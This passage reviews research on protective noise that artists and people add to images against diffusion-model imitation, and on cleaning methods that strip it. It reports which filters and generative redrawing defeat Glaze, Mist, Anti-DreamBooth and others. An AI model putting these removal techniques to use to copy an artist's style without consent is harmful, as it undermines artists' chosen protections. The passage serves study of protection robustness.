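The reversal also changes who can adapt. Someone attacking a filtered classifier can study the filter first, which is why attacks such as BPDA work so well. A protector has to publish the image before knowing how anyone will clean it, and the person cleaning it can compare several methods or wait for a better one. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that cleaning methods that were too weak as defenses have become strong attacks for this reason. Filters work best against perturbations made without knowledge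 of them, and protectors usually lack that knowledge.

### What the noise targets

Most protective noise targets latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers called its latent representation. A second network, the denoiser, learns to remove random noise from these grids, so it can turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. To imitate an artist, a user fine-tunes the model by training it further on a few of the artist's pictures.

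Glaze and Mist attack the encoder. They look for a perturbation δ that minimizes

‖E(x + δ) − t‖²

while keeping the visible change small. Here E is the encoder, x is the artwork and t is the latent representation of a different picture. Glaze gets t from a copy of the artwork redrawn in another style, so a model trained on the protected picture learns the wrong style. PhotoGuard, which protects pictures from editing, can use a plain gray image instead.

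Anti-DreamBooth protects people from DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of a person so that it can depict that person. It adds noise to the photographs, chosen to make the denoiser's errors as large as possible. Because fine-tuning changes the denoiser, Anti-DreamBooth alternates between improving the noise and training a practice model on the protected photographs.

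### Bilateral and guided filters on protected faces

*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested edge-preserving filters on Anti-DreamBooth and three methods derived from it. Like AdverseCleaner, it applied a bilateral filter repeatedly and then a guided filter, with the unfiltered picture as the guide. It compared this with two generative cleaners, DiffPure and GrIDPure. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. GrIDPure does this in smaller steps on overlapping tiles.

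They then trained DreamBooth on the cleaned photographs and used a face-recognition network to compare the generated portraits with real photographs of the person. Without any protection, the average similarity was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the similarity with each protection:

| Protection | No cleaning | Bilateral and guided filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
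| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The two filters, which need no training, completely undid SimAC and DisDiff by this measure and did at least as well as the diffusion models. Against Anti-DreamBooth, they closed only about half of the gap. The generated faces also remained poor, with a quality score of 0.34, compared with 0.65 after DiffPure and 0.66 without protection. Anti-DreamBooth therefore kept part of its effect after filtering, although Chen and colleagues conclude that no protection keeps its effect after cleaning.

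AdverseCleaner, too, removed only part of the protection in the tests by Xue and Chen. The unfiltered guide may be partly responsible in both cases, but Chen and colleagues also ran the two filters only together, so their results don't show whether it was.

High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth puts stronger noise in areas of fine detail, where edge-preserving filters smooth least. Chen and colleagues observed that its noise was harder to remove than the others', and suggested that future work explore varying the noise across the picture. But the similarity was already 0.65 before any cleaning, so this version gave almost no protection for a filter to remove.

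The figures are for one person, though Chen and colleagues report that the findings hold for others. They also list Gaussian blur among the operations that defeat such noise but give no results for it. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), face similarity after a light Gaussian blur was 0.379 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.400 with no protection, so very little of the protection remained.

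*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion still could not produce reasonable edits of pictures protected by PhotoGuard after a Gaussian blur. The blur also destroyed much of the pictures' content, so the failure could be due to either that loss or the surviving noise. Testing a filter that keeps outlines sharp would help separate the two explanations.

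### Redrawing the picture

A filter can only recombine the pixel values already in a picture, whereas a generative cleaner replaces fine detail with an estimate of what a clean picture would show. It does this even along outlines, where edge-preserving filters leave the most noise.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, compared several cleaners of this kind. Their most successful method, noisy upscaling, covers the perturbation with random noise and then has a generative model redraw the picture at a higher resolution. They used work by five historical and five contemporary artists, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each. Paid raters then compared imitations learned from protected pictures with imitations learned from unprotected ones. A score of 50 percent means that raters preferred each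 kind equally often. These are the average scores for image quality:

| Cleaning | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Random noise only | 20.6% | 29.6% | 21.0% |
| DiffPure | 26.6% | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0% | 39.4% | 42.8% |

When Hönig and colleagues took the best of four cleaning methods for each image, the scores rose to between 56.6 and 62.0 percent. These scores overstate the methods' success, because they used the raters' own votes to pick the best method. Even if each method were exactly as good as having no protection, picking the best of four this way would produce a score above 50 percent by chance.

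Glaze did worse than its developers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. Their original evaluation implied a score of at most 10 percent. Hönig and colleagues trace the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software, which an artist cannot control. Protection also varied widely by artist, with quality scores for Glaze ranging from 12 to 56 percent after noisy upscaling.

The study did not include an edge-preserving filter, so it can't tell us how much noisy upscaling improves on one for artwork.

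The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of the protection of version 1 and weakened version 2.0. They objected that it also discards the artist's pixels, so an imitator who removes more of the noise loses more of the style. In their tests, upscaling most degraded faces, textured art and high-contrast art, while art with smooth, flat colors was most vulnerable to imitation. The team first tested their own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images.

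The team responded by releasing Glaze 2.1, which added resistance to noisy upscaling. Later that year, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a network trained to remove Glaze 2.1's protection.

More recent cleaners don't need to be built specifically to remove protective noise. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general models that edit a picture according to a text instruction. They tested six protection schemes in eight case studies, and also tried a Gaussian blur in some of the case studies.

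One scheme, UnGANable, adds noise to photographs of faces to prevent deepfake editing. Without cleaning, the editing system recovered none of the identities. It recovered 63 percent after a blur, 48 percent after DiffPure and 78 percent after Stable Diffusion 3. A simple filter can therefore work better than a generative cleaner. The blurred pictures were slightly closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, than those from Stable Diffusion 3, but the system recovered fewer identities from them. Liao and colleagues had also found that lower pixel error did not guarantee better results when they filtered images for classifiers.

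The blur did not remove PRC, a watermark that a generator spreads through the latent representation as it makes a picture. The detector found the mark in every blurred picture, but in only 26 percent of those redrawn with FLUX, another image generator. A watermark identifies a picture's source rather than preventing its use, but the result shows that blur can leave intact a mark that redrawing usually removes.

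Their evidence on Mist is less clear. They trained a generator on protected Van Gogh paintings, and a classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3 percent of the resulting images. Cleaning the paintings with FLUX raised that share to 74.6 percent, but Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4.1 percent. In a separate study with cat pictures, viewers found no significant difference in quality between images learned from Mist-protected pictures and those learned from clean ones, so there may have been little protection left to remove.

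Larger and newer models generally removed more of the protection, and Pleimling and colleagues expect this to continue. They did not test a bilateral, guided or median filter.

### Designing noise to survive cleaning

Protectors have responded by making their noise harder to separate from the picture. Kim and colleagues observed that existing methods add too much fine-grained variation. Natural pictures contain relatively little of it, so the noise stands out even if people can't see it. Their method, BlurGuard, blurs the noise but not the picture:

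1. A network divides the picture into regions, about five on average.
2. The algorithm chooses a blur width σᵣ for each region r, using random noise as a trial perturbation. It looks for widths that change the picture's power spectrum as little as possible.
3. It fixes these widths and optimizes the noise δ to disrupt the generator's encoder, again penalizing changes to the spectrum.

The protected picture is

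x̂ = x + Σᵣ Mᵣ · G(δ; σᵣ)

where Mᵣ is 1 inside region r and 0 elsewhere, and G is a Gaussian blur. The power spectrum records how much of a picture's variation is broad and how much is fine. To compare two spectra, BlurGuard divides them into bands and takes the largest mismatch:

max over bands b of | log( P_b(x̂) / P_b(x) ) |

where P_b is the average power in band b. Using separate regions lets the algorithm keep finer noise where it affects the overall spectrum least.

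Kim and colleagues protected 80 pictures with a budget of 16 levels, cleaned each with seven methods and counted the result that was worst for the protector. The table shows the Fréchet inception distance between edits of protected and unprotected pictures, so a higher number means stronger protection:

| Protection | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 93% |
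| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 46% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 39% |

BlurGuard keeps the largest share partly because it starts with much less. After cleaning, it is about 10 percent ahead of the next best method, AdvDM. With a budget of 8 levels, it barely leads AdvDM (84.4 against 83.3), and for imitating artists' styles, Mist scores higher than BlurGuard (194.0 against 181.9). Pleimling and colleagues warn that this distance is unreliable for small sets of pictures.

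The blurring does seem useful, though. Adding it to Mist raised the score after cleaning from 91.0 to 137.9. BlurGuard's noise also disturbed the structure of the protected pictures less than the other methods' noise. Using one blur width for the whole picture instead of one per region lowered BlurGuard's score from 107.9 to 96.6, so adapting the blur to the picture's content accounts for some of the benefit.

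The seven cleaning methods were JPEG compression, upscaling and various generative cleaners. None was an edge-preserving filter, and noise that survives JPEG may not survive one. A Gaussian blur 1 pixel wide removes a checkerboard almost completely but keeps 73 percent of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels. If those stripes started at 16 levels on a flat patch, the guided filter would keep only about 11 percent of them, according to its formula and the settings used in the earlier comparison of filters. Stripes that repeat every 36 pixels would mostly survive both filters. BlurGuard's resistance to edge-preserving filters therefore depends on how widely it blurs the noise and how much of that noise lies in textured areas.

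Other methods directly optimize the noise to survive cleaning. MetaCloak averages over random changes to the picture, much as an attacker uses EoT against a random filter. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* trains a network to produce noise and rewards noise that still works after cleaning. After a light blur, face similarity was 0.323 with MetaCloak and 0.165 with the new method, or 0.240 when the new method was trained without that reward. The paper also notes that, even without cleaning, noise designed for an older version of Stable Diffusion no longer matches the features it targets in a newer version with a different encoder.

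Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, attack the generative cleaner so that it distorts the picture as it redraws it. They say this is difficult because the cleaners they studied have no vulnerable encoder and do not learn from the protected picture. The cleaners also fix the picture's broad structure early, which leaves mainly fine detail for the protector to disturb. Yang and colleagues therefore push the cleaner toward wrong fine detail, whereas BlurGuard moves noise away from fine detail to resist removal. Noise designed for one cleaner may not work against another.

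Pleimling and colleagues tried to make UnGANable's noise resist their cleaner by running the cleaner after every optimization step. Of 17 faces they had previously cleaned successfully, the new noise protected only about three. They consider broad, low-frequency noise more promising, but the example they studied, a watermark called VINE, concentrated its noise near the picture's borders. Cropping away 0.7 percent of the picture reduced detection of the watermark from 100 to 6.6 percent.

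Some developers of protective noise now test it against edge-preserving filters. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), which protects photographs from being turned into videos, includes AdverseCleaner among the cleaning methods in its tests. *DIA* (2025) tested several protections, including Glaze, on 700 pictures and reports that all of them kept some effect after cleaning with AdverseCleaner and other methods. But that may not be enough to stop an imitator, who only needs a usable result.

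### Whether imperfect protection helps artists

Artists worry that imitators will copy their styles without permission and take their customers. By 2024, people had downloaded style-protection tools more than a million times. Hönig and colleagues argue that these tools create a false sense of security, since artists who trust them may publish work they would otherwise have kept private. The researchers' cleaning methods used techniques that predate the protections, so imitators could already have been using them. The researchers told the developers about the weaknesses before publishing, which gave the Glaze team time to prepare an update.

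The Glaze team thanked them for this but disagreed about its implications. They compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. They write that artists understand this and will apply new versions to their pictures as needed. Hönig and colleagues reply that an update can't protect copies that imitators have already downloaded or that remain in internet archives. Kim and colleagues add that a single unprotected public copy is enough to defeat the protection.

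Whether a protection tool helps artists depends on what they would do without it. Artists who have to show work online to find customers benefit even if the tool stops only careless imitators, although it adds some visible noise to their images. But those who publish only because the tool seems safe may end up worse off. Both groups need to know how well the protection works, which is a strong reason to publish these tests.

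Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the limits of protective tools. A few took part and acknowledged that the imitations of their styles had succeeded, but there were too few of them for a statistical result. The study therefore relied on raters who were mostly not artists. Hönig and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that non-artists are potential buyers of art, so an imitation that convinces them can still hurt an artist's business.
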